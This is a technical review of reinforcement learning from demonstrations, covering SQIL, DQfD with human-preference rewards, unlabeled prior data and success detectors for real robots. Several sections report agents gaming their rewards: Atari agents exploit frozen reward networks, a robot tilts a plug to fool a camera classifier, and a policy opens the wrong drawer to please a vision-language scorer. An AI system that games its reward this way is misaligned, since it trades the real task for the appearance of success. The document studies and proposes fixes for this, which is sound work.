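Methods that use demonstrations only to guide exploration depend just as heavily on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (Dong, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to shape the random noise in the agent's actions. Without a success reward, the agent had no signal to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

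The argument holds only if the constant reward is exactly zero. If every step gives a reward of −1 and success ends the attempt, then with γ = 0.9 the final push has a value of −1 and the move before it −1.9, while never finishing has a value of −10. The agent can learn the task even though every transition has the same reward, because the end of the attempt signals success. An experiment that removes the success reward therefore has to remove this signal too.

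Imitation losses can still teach the agent to copy the demonstrator when every reward is zero. In DQfD, the TD losses and the margin loss all reach zero if each demonstrated action has a value of 0 and the alternatives have values of −0.8 or below. Once the agent tries an alternative, the TD losses push its value back up towards 0. In a tabular example with equal weights, equally frequent replay and TD targets fixed at 0, the demonstrated action settles at 0.25 and the alternative at −0.25, so the agent keeps copying the demonstrator. How much performance is lost by relying on imitation alone varies by task. DQfD beat pure imitation on 39 of 42 Atari games, and behaviour cloning alone almost never stacked three blocks.

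The Q-filter can remove even this fallback, because if the critic's estimate is 0 for every action, the demonstrator's action never scores higher than the agent's. In a real network, small errors in the estimates would determine which demonstrations the agent imitates. The tolerance that Rigter and colleagues added wouldn't help, because it would also be 0.

### When only the demonstrations have a reward

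Suppose the last step of each demonstration keeps its reward of 1, but the agent's own successes get 0. This could happen if a person labelled the demonstrations and nobody built a success detector for the agent's own attempts.

The critic then sees the same push with two different labels and learns their average. In the plug demonstrations, 4% of transitions are rewarded pushes. With an equal split between demonstrations and the agent's own data, the value of the push depends on how often the agent succeeds:

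| Successful pushes in the agent's own data | Learned value of the push |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 4%, as in the demonstrations | 0.5 |
| 10%, one every ten steps | 0.29 |

The critic assigns a lower value to success as the agent improves. With a demonstration ratio of 1/256, this value would fall to about 0.004 once the agent matched the demonstrator's success rate. It would fall to zero if the agent stopped replaying demonstrations after its first successes, as Schuck and colleagues' robots did.

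Halving every value doesn't change which action is best, so the agent may keep inserting the plug for some time. It can also still find shortcuts to the demonstrated push, but it can't learn a new way to finish. If it presses the plug straight in from the align position, that movement appears in none of the demonstrations, only in the agent's own transition, which has a reward of 0.

### SQIL: a reward for being a demonstration

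Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, used this kind of labelling deliberately. SQIL stands for soft Q imitation learning, and it needs no task reward at all:

1. The agent fills a buffer with demonstrations and gives every transition in them a reward of 1, whether or not it completes the task.
2. It acts in the environment and stores its own transitions with a reward of 0.
3. It draws half of each batch from the demonstrations and half from its own experience.
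4. It updates its Q-values on the whole batch and returns to step 2.

The updates use soft Q-learning, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The value of a state is then a smooth version of the maximum:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Training minimises

$$\delta^2(D_{\text{demo}}, 1) + \lambda\, \delta^2(D_{\text{own}}, 0)$$

where δ²(D, r) is the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′) over the data in D.

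A cloned policy has not learned how to return to the demonstrated path after a mistake, but SQIL assigns value to moves that lead back to it. With γ = 0.9 and an ordinary maximum, the five demonstrated moves of the plug task, from lift to push, have values of 4.10, 3.44, 2.71, 1.9 and 1. If the plug has drifted sideways, a move that brings it back to the align position earns no reward but has a value of 0.9 × 2.71, or 2.44. The agent can learn to make this move without a demonstration of the recovery.

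A weakness of these values is that they fall as the plug gets closer to the socket, because fewer rewarded steps remain. At the align position, moving the plug back a step has a value of 0.9 × 3.44, or 3.10, which is more than the 2.71 for aligning it. An agent could therefore prefer to undo its progress and repeat the demonstration. This problem doesn't arise in the same way in a task that goes on indefinitely, such as running.

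### Why a reward of 1 amounts to imitation

SQIL's rewards come from a rearrangement of the behaviour-cloning loss. In soft Q-learning, the log-probability of the demonstrator's action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so BC minimises V(s) − Q(s, a). The reward that the Q-values imply for a step is x = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Reddy and colleagues start from a regularised form of BC that adds a penalty of λx², to keep these implied rewards small. For a demonstration transition, the total loss is

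$$V(s) - Q(s,a) + \lambda x^2 = \left[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\right] - x + \lambda x^2$$

Completing the square gives

$$\lambda x^2 - x = \lambda\left(x - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{4\lambda}$$

The squared term is a TD loss with a constant reward of 1/(2λ), which is 1 when λ = ½. The agent's own transitions have only the penalty and no BC loss, so their reward is 0. If γ is 1, the bracketed values cancel along the recording and leave only the value of the first state, which SQIL drops.

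The reward of 1 therefore comes from the imitation loss and carries no information about success. The derivation also applies approximately to DQfD when all its rewards are zero. Like regularised BC, DQfD would then combine an imitation loss on the demonstrations with zero-reward TD losses on all the data, although its imitation loss is a margin loss. Such an agent might recover from mistakes better than one trained only by behavioural cloning.

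### How well SQIL works

The main experiments started the agents either where the demonstrations began or somewhere new. In Car Racing, the new start turned the car 90 degrees from the track's direction. In Lunar Lander, it was a position that never appears in the demonstrations. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), one of the comparison methods, uses a discriminator's score as its only reward. The table lists average scores for Car Racing and the best success rate over 100 consecutive attempts for Lunar Lander.

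| | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, new start | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| Demonstrator | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

SQIL had no clear advantage over behavioral cloning from the usual start. From the new start, the cloned driver went straight into the grass, while SQIL's agent turned back onto the road and followed the track. SQIL also beat cloning on three Atari games and did about as well as GAIL on two simulated running tasks.

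Practice was essential to SQIL's success from the new start in Lunar Lander. SQIL succeeded only 12% of the time when it trained on the demonstrations alone, and 47% when the extra data came from random actions. Regularised behavioural cloning (BC) reached 66%, well above ordinary BC but below SQIL. Reddy and colleagues think the extra term for the first state's value explains the difference.

The original version of GAIL did better than SQIL on this test, with 98% success. Its rewards were always negative and stopped when the attempt ended, so the agent had an incentive to land quickly. Like a penalty of 1 per step, these rewards gave the agent information about the task without an explicit success reward. On Breakout, where the aim is to stay alive, a version with positive rewards gave the agent an incentive to keep playing, and it also beat SQIL.

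### Why SQIL can get worse late in training

As the agent improves, more of its own transitions resemble the demonstrations, and SQIL labels them all 0. The average reward for an action is then

$$r_{\text{average}}(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + \lambda\, d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where d_E and d_π are the shares of the demonstrator's and the agent's transitions that show this action in this state. Before the agent can do the task, the average reward for a demonstrated move is close to 1. If λ is 1 and the agent makes the move as often as the demonstrator, it falls to 0.5. This is the minimum that Reddy and colleagues give, but the formula shows that it can go lower where the agent visits a state more often than the demonstrator. At three times as often, it is 0.25.

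SQIL's policy becomes more random as the difference in reward between actions shrinks. If two actions lead to equally good states and their rewards differ by 1, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. If they differ by 0.5, it does so 62% of the time. Good behaviour can shrink this difference, which makes the agent less likely to repeat that behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues found that the falling reward did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled, but they tested this with only two random seeds. The Lunar Lander scores come from each agent's best stretch, so they would not show a later decline. In the two experiments in the table, λ was 0.01 for Car Racing and one millionth for Lunar Lander, so the zero rewards for the agent's own experience barely lowered the average reward. The other experiments used λ = 1.

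Later work tried to fix these instabilities. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) note in *LS-IQ* that methods of this family often mishandle absorbing states, which the agent can't leave, such as the end of a successful attempt. Their method handles these states separately, and its gains were largest on tasks that have them. *RAPID* (2025) applies the method to fast drone flight, where attempts often end at a goal or in a collision. It calculates the value of those endings directly instead of estimating it with the critic, which made training more stable.

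### DQfD with a learned reward

People can often recognise better behaviour even when nobody can write a test for success. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used such judgements to replace the game score in DQfD. They first trained the agent to imitate the demonstrations and recorded it playing. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward r̂ that would explain the choices:

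$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the network predicts that the annotator will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. After a second round of pre-training with these rewards, the agent played for 50 million steps while the annotator compared new clips and the network kept learning. The agent recalculated the rewards for every batch.

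In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. Even so, the 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the agent's play. The demonstrations helped greatly in four games. The table compares the scores in those games with the scores that Hester and colleagues reported, using the same recordings, for DQfD with the true reward and for imitation alone.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Imitation only | Demonstrator's average |
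|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 106,000 | 35,000 | 5,900 | 71,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,640 | 3,000 | 580 | 33,200 |
| Private Eye | 42,500 | 52,000 | 43,000 | 72,400 |
| Q*bert | 21,800 | 14,000 | 5,100 | 89,200 |

The learned reward recovered much of the performance that imitation alone had lost, except in Private Eye, where imitation was already hard to beat. On Hero, the agent with the true reward beat the demonstrator, while the agent with the learned reward scored only half the demonstrator's average. The comparisons are rough because the two studies used different settings, and Ibarz and colleagues also hid the ends of games from the agent.

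That last change helps explain the worst result, on Seaquest, where the agent scored 500 with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true one. The player has to bring a submarine up for air, but the agent never learned to do this because the small penalty for losing a game mattered less than the extra time it gained for shooting enemies.

The scores in the table come from runs that also generated comparisons automatically, by marking a demonstrated clip as better than a clip of the agent's early play. This resembles SQIL's labelling, but it used only agent clips from before the main training, so it didn't mark good later behaviour as bad. The automatic comparisons helped on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but hurt on Breakout because the demonstrator played badly.

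Human annotators did worse than the program on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which did not lower the real score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

### Exploiting the learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents learned to exploit errors in the networks, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed. DQfD's demonstrations and imitation loss didn't prevent this.

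When the annotator kept comparing new clips, the exploits appeared in the clips and the network learned to predict lower rewards for them. In some runs, scores still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose. A fixed reward that works for one agent may therefore fail for the next, because that agent may visit states that the earlier comparisons didn't cover.

The same pattern appears in a test from *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), in which the agent's reward is an estimate of its progress through the task. The success rate rose at first, then fell even as the total reward kept rising. Using the estimate as a potential made training stable.

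The imitation (margin) loss seems to matter more when the reward is unreliable. When Ibarz and colleagues phased it out, the agent improved on Enduro, where it could beat the demonstrator, but scored lower on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ape-X DQfD, which had the true reward, performed only slightly worse without its margin loss.

### Prior data without reward labels

In another common case, the agent receives the true reward during practice, but its recordings have no reward labels. The simplest solution is to give every recorded transition a reward of 0, or the lowest reward in the task. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this can work surprisingly well for agents that learn only from recordings, if a smaller set of data has true labels.

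With a sparse reward, nearly all these zero labels are correct, but the few wrong ones are on the rewarded transitions, from which the agent could have learned where the reward is. Until the agent succeeds on its own, every label in both buffers is 0, so the demonstrations can't guide it. Once it succeeds, the wrong zeros lower the learned value of success, as the zeros in SQIL do, but the effect weakens if the agent replays more of its own successes.

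Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, labelled recordings optimistically instead. Their method, ExPLORe, runs RLPD with the following reward for each recorded transition:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \frac{1}{L} \left\lVert f_\phi(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward predicted by a network trained on the agent's own experience. The second measures novelty. The network f̄ has fixed random weights and L outputs, and f_φ learns to match those outputs on transitions the agent has experienced, so their outputs differ most where the agent hasn't been.

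Suppose the agent has never reached the socket. The recorded push might get an estimated reward of 0 and a novelty score of 0.8, so its label is 0.8, and TD updates carry this value back to the earlier moves. If the agent follows them and seats the plug, the estimated reward rises towards 1 while the novelty fades. If a recorded movement leads nowhere useful, its label falls towards 0 and the agent tries another. Unlike an ordinary curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for new states it has already reached, these labels can draw it towards states that appear only in the recordings.

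Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the reward labels from the recordings for six mazes, three robot-hand tasks and three camera-based tasks. ExPLORe learned nearly as well as RLPD with true labels in the mazes and robot-hand tasks, and faster on one robot-hand task, moving a ball. It fell further behind RLPD on the camera-based tasks. Using estimated rewards without the novelty term worked poorly in the mazes but was competitive on the robot-hand tasks, and none of the other methods without labels came close to RLPD with true labels overall.

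When every transition that moved towards the goal was deleted from the data for one large maze, RLPD failed even with true labels, because no chain of recorded steps led to the reward. ExPLORe still learned, because the optimistic labels led the agent to the recorded places and it worked out the movements itself. When the recordings contained nothing near the goal, ExPLORe succeeded only if the agent also earned a novelty bonus for its own experience.

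The main effect of missing labels on old data is therefore slower learning, as long as the agent explores well enough to find the reward. Its own successes then correct for the missing labels, which can't happen in SQIL.

### Same demonstrations, different reward

An experiment could isolate the value of the success reward by giving two online agents the same demonstrations to replay and removing the reward for one. No test of exactly this kind appears to have been published. The closest recent comparison, in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025), uses agents that learn from fixed recordings without interacting with the environment.

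In one experiment, the best recording in each of 23 datasets served as the demonstration, and all rewards were deleted. Every transition was then scored by its distance from the demonstration, measured to either the nearest demonstrated state or the nearest one at the same stage of the task. The table gives total scores for the IQL algorithm, with ten runs per dataset.

| Datasets | Cloning only | True reward | Nearest state | Nearest state at the same stage |
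|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 454 | 709 | 679 | 709 |
| Robot hand (8) | 129 | 148 | 129 | 134 |
| Mazes (6) | 103 | 390 | 404 | 384 |

In the mazes, where the true reward is sparse, removing it made almost no difference to the final result. But some information about success remained, because the researchers used the true rewards to choose the demonstration.

Agents of this kind can learn even when every reward is zero, which seems to contradict the derivation above. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recordings with true, zero, random or reversed rewards. Many agents trained with wrong rewards matched or beat cloned policies, and a few beat agents trained with the true reward. These algorithms are pessimistic about actions outside the recordings, which works like a hidden reward for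 staying close to the data. If failed recordings stop early, staying close to the data also means avoiding failure.

When all the recordings had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. RLPD limits extreme estimates but doesn't keep the agent near the recordings, so it would gain little from this effect. Offline comparisons may therefore understate what an online agent loses without a success reward.

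Dong, Omori and Ross also tested online learning on nine robot-arm tasks. Agents had two demonstrations and learned from the distance scores instead of a task reward. With the nearest-state score, they never succeeded on any task, perhaps because an agent can stay close to the demonstration by remaining at its starting point. Matching by stage raised their average success rate to 49%, compared with 21% for agents trained on the true sparse reward.

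The scores for the sparse reward come from an earlier paper, and nothing indicates that those agents had demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't show that the success reward is unnecessary. Most of those agents barely learned. But on the two tasks where they learned well, they succeeded about 86% of the time, compared with 23% and 62% for the stage-matched agents. Distance scores made it easier to start learning, while the success reward led to better final results once the agent could find it.

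*ReGIL* (2026) uses a similar score with a single demonstration and keeps the agent close to a buffer of successful attempts. Copying those attempts worked well at first, and reinforcement learning with the score then improved the results. The agent still benefits from information about which attempts succeeded, because the buffer contains only those attempts.

Outperforming the demonstrator is harder when the reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations. On one running dataset of mediocre quality, ReBRAC, a stronger algorithm than IQL, scored 65.6 with the true reward, 44 to 51 with four rewards based on the demonstration, and cloning scored 42.4. A faster way of running takes the agent away from the demonstrated states, so a reward based on distance from those states penalizes the improvement. The learned reward of Ibarz and colleagues did not have this limit, because annotators could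 prefer play that was better than the demonstrations. Their agent averaged 19 points on Pong, while the demonstrator averaged −8.

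## Measuring success on real robots

A simulator can check for success because it stores the exact position of every object. A physical robot has joint sensors and cameras, but none of these produces a reward, so someone has to build a detector that determines whether each attempt succeeded. The critic uses the detector's rewards to estimate the value of earlier steps, so the detector's mistakes also distort those estimates.

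The table compares four common detectors. The classifier figures come from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), and the vision-language figures come from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026).

| Detector | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Measured positions | Sensors and calibration for each task | The part slips or bends, so the measurement is wrong |
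| Trained image classifier | About 1,200 labelled images per task, collected in 5 minutes | Wrong on 1% to 5% of test images |
| Person pressing a key | Someone has to watch every attempt | Slips and unclear outcomes, at a rate that studies seldom measure |
| Vision-language model | 0.26 seconds per attempt and about $0.19 of computing per 1,000 attempts | About 5% on a familiar robot and 22% in unfamiliar laboratories |

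Position measurements suit rigid parts. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists motion sensors on door handles, scales under objects and motion-capture markers among the equipment researchers have used. This equipment is expensive and slow to set up, and hard to attach to rope or food.

### SERL: from 20 demonstrations to a trained robot

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, combined a detector, RLPD and automatic resets in one software package. Training works as follows:

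1. A person steers the arm with a 3D mouse and records 20 demonstrations, which go into the prior-data buffer.
2. If positions can't show whether the task is done, a classifier learns to tell images of success from images of failure. It outputs a probability of success, p, and the reward is log p. This is close to 0 when the classifier is confident of success and −4.6 when p is 1%.
3. The robot practises while RLPD draws half of each batch from the demonstrations. A low-level controller limits the contact force so that random actions don't break anything.
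4. After each attempt, the arm moves to a new starting position. If the task moves a loose object, a second agent learns to put the object back and has its own success detector.

The table compares SERL, which used 20 demonstrations, with behaviour cloning trained on 100. The cloning figures are approximate because they come from the reported ratios between the two methods.

| Task | Detector | Training time | SERL | Cloning |
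|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a part into a circuit board | Measured position | 20 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | Classifier | 31 minutes | 100% | 20% |
| Moving an object between bins | Classifier | 105 minutes for both directions | 100% | 60% |

Each SERL result comes from 100 trials, so a true failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. Researchers at the University of Washington also used SERL to train a different robot to insert a peg. Training took 19 minutes and 20 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded in all 100 trials. These results show how much practice adds to demonstrations. The study didn't include a SERL agent trained without demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

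### HIL-SERL: adding human corrections

HIL-SERL, also from 2024, extends SERL by letting a person take over when the robot gets stuck or is about to fail. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The person's corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the agent's buffer, while the agent's actions go only into the agent's buffer.

This gives corrections a lot of influence. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 transitions and the agent's buffer contains 32,000, of which 1,000 are corrections. The corrections make up 3% of the robot's experience but 18% of each batch, because they are also added to the demonstration buffer, where they make up a third of the transitions.

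Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values early in training. Short, specific corrections worked better.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task. The table lists some of the tasks, with an imitation agent's success rate for comparison.

| Task | Detector accuracy | Training time | Imitation |
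|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 97% | 1.5 hours | 29% |
| Clipping a USB cable | 97% | 1.25 hours | 95% |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 95% | 1 hour | 35% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 98% | 2 hours | 41% |
| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 96% | 6 hours | 2% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 97% | 1 hour | 46% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | A person judged each attempt | 1.25 hours | 8% |

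Imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate across all the tasks. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. For most tasks, the imitation agent had as many demonstrations and training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, so the gap is good evidence that learning from the reward works better than only copying. The exceptions were Jenga and pan flipping, where corrections are impractical and the imitation agents cloned 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

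### What demonstrations and corrections each contributed

Luo and colleagues removed the human data in stages on three tasks. The agent without corrections received 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number.

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

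Demonstrations alone were enough for pan flipping, and they raised the success rate on the memory card task from zero to about half. The Jenga robot also learned from 30 demonstrations without corrections. On the dashboard task, the robot always failed without corrections, even with 200 demonstrations, and always succeeded with them.

Corrections probably help because they start from the robot's mistakes, such as a jammed panel, which clean demonstrations leave out. However, the study did not include an agent trained with corrections but without initial demonstrations. A person who takes over often enough also provides examples of success, so it isn't clear whether the 20 recordings were necessary once someone was supervising the robot.

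### How false positives mislead Q-learning

Suppose a detector wrongly reports success on 1% of unsuccessful steps, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in a failed 100-step episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If the robot succeeds in one of its first 100 attempts, it also receives a reward in about 63 of the 99 failures, so only about one in 64 rewarded attempts is a real success. An error rate of 3% would produce a false success in 95% of failed attempts.

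Random errors like these make good and bad behaviour harder to tell apart. If a detection ends the attempt and γ is 0.99, doing nothing for up to 100 steps has an expected return of about 0.44 instead of 0. Random errors don't favour any particular state, but real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes because similar images produce similar outputs, and the agent can exploit these repeated mistakes.

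In the five-move plug example, with γ = 0.9, suppose tilting the plug in front of the socket makes it look inserted in the camera image. The robot tilts the plug by accident, receives a reward of 1, and the attempt ends. Tilting from the align position is now worth 1, while the demonstrated move is worth 0.81. TD updates pass the false reward back to the earlier moves like a real one, so the robot returns to the tilt more often.

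The mistake doesn't have to happen every time. If the detector fires on 30% of the steps while the robot holds the tilt, holding it is worth

$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 0.811$$

which is still slightly more than the demonstrated move.

Replaying the demonstrations doesn't correct this. They keep the estimate for the demonstrated move near 0.81 but contain no evidence about the tilt, just as they contain none about the untried twist. They can even make the problem more likely by leading the robot to the socket, where near misses look most like successes. Adding an imitation loss may not be enough, since Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents with DQfD's imitation loss and the agents still exploited a learned reward.

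High accuracy on test images is weak evidence that a success classifier will stay accurate during reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL trained its classifiers on images that people collected by steering the robot, and people have no reason to search for poses that the classifier would mistake for success. A policy can learn to reach those poses because it is rewarded for them.

### Why missed successes do less harm

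A false negative occurs when the agent succeeds but gets no reward. If the detector randomly misses 30% of successful steps, a robot that keeps the plug seated will usually get its reward on the next step. With γ = 0.9, these misses lower the value of the final push from 1 to 0.96 without making any wrong action more valuable.

Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of error on an arm-reaching task, using DDPG with relabelled goals. The agent still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which used simulated reward models and an on-policy learner, also found false positives more harmful. This is partly because failed steps vastly outnumber successful ones early in training, so the same error rate produces many more false positives than false negatives.

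Systematic misses are more serious. If a cable always hides the seated plug from the camera, the robot never receives a reward for inserting it, and waiting another step doesn't help.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to train the classifier on more failures. HIL-SERL typically uses about 1,000 negative images and 200 positive ones, and for some tasks the researchers added examples that the classifier had mislabeled. They didn't measure how much these additions helped.

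SERL also supports VICE, a method that retrains the classifier during practice and labels every state the agent visits as a failure. If the robot finds a pose that the classifier mistakes for a success, that pose soon becomes a negative example. But the robot's real successes become negative examples too, much as SQIL gives a reward of 0 to the agent's good behaviour. The SERL experiments used ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how well VICE works. The clearest evidence for retraining comes from Ibarz and colleagues, whose annotators corrected the reward by judging new clips of the agent's play.

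Another option is to require two detections in a row. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false detection, this cuts the chance of a false success in a 100-step episode from 63% to about 1%, but adds a short delay. It helps much less with the tilted plug, because the second image looks like the first. Neither SERL nor HIL-SERL reports testing repeated confirmation.

Some direct evidence supports raising the threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whole attempts and found that its plain yes-or-no answers labeled too many failures as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. A stricter threshold can miss more real successes, but missed successes usually do less harm than false positives.

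### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model can judge success on a new task from camera images and a written instruction, without a classifier trained for that task. RoboJev estimates the probability of success from ten frames of an attempt. Chen reports that its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2% on 268 attempts by a familiar type of robot and 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories not in its robot training data. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 93.3% on the first set with only four frames, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

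RoboJev classifies each attempt once, which avoids the hundred chances for error in the earlier example. But when success is rare, most reported successes can still be false. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 95.2% accuracy, about half of the reported successes are false, and at 78.2%, about 84% are. Chen didn't use RoboJev to train a robot. Some outcomes are also hard for people to judge from video. A human labeller found 65 of 200 community clips ambiguous.

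Other studies did train agents with these models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut kept collecting more predicted reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way, while its own specialised model failed more often by giving a signal too weak to learn from. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, but only 2 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

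A rising success rate doesn't prove that the detector is sound. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a vision-language reward model. They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
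|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion, from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score made the robot better at the task but nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. Robometer's overall accuracy hid this problem, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer. In a related test, its success detector classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, compared with 73% of real successes.

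The last row shows a fix whose effect was measured. The simulator redrew each attempt with all objects not mentioned in the instruction returned to their starting positions, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This fix requires a simulator or some other way to redraw the scene. The policies were trained with PPO, without demonstration replay, but the uncorrected scores would also reward Q-learning for opening the wrong drawer.

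### Fine-tuning large robot policies

Recent work often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into movements. Some methods keep the demonstrations in later training. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes ConRFT as training the model to imitate a small set of demonstrations and learn Q-values from recorded data, after which the robot practises with human help. RECAP trains the whole model on a mix of demonstrations, the model's own attempts and corrections, giving more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage. It more than doubled the rate at which robots completed long tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry.

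*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines demonstration replay with a vision-language model that estimates progress and decides when the task is done. Success on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. This is encouraging for automatic success detection, but the progress estimates are a dense reward, so the result doesn't show how well replay works with only a success signal.

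*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used only a sparse reward, with a person marking each episode as a success or failure. Its method, RLT, adapts a large model using 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then freezes it. A small actor and critic learn to improve the large model's movements, with a penalty for straying too far from them. The replay buffer starts with the large model's attempts instead of the demonstrations, and the new actor's attempts and human corrections are added later.

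On a difficult screw-driving task, RLT raised success from 20% to 65%. On a task that involved plugging in an Ethernet cable, half of RLT's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part, so imitation still mattered even though the demonstrations were not in the replay buffer.

HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task effectively with the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way it chooses one action at a time, 50 times a second, which leaves hundreds of steps between the first action and the reward. RLT chooses actions in chunks of ten. HIL-SERL's perfect scores came from tasks with ten actions a second and at most 200 steps, and this comparison suggests they may not carry over to longer sequences.

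RLT trained for 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, and a person had to judge whether each one succeeded. The same person chose when to switch from the large model to the small actor and sometimes corrected the robot. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could automate some of this work, but the robot could then learn to exploit the reward models' errors.
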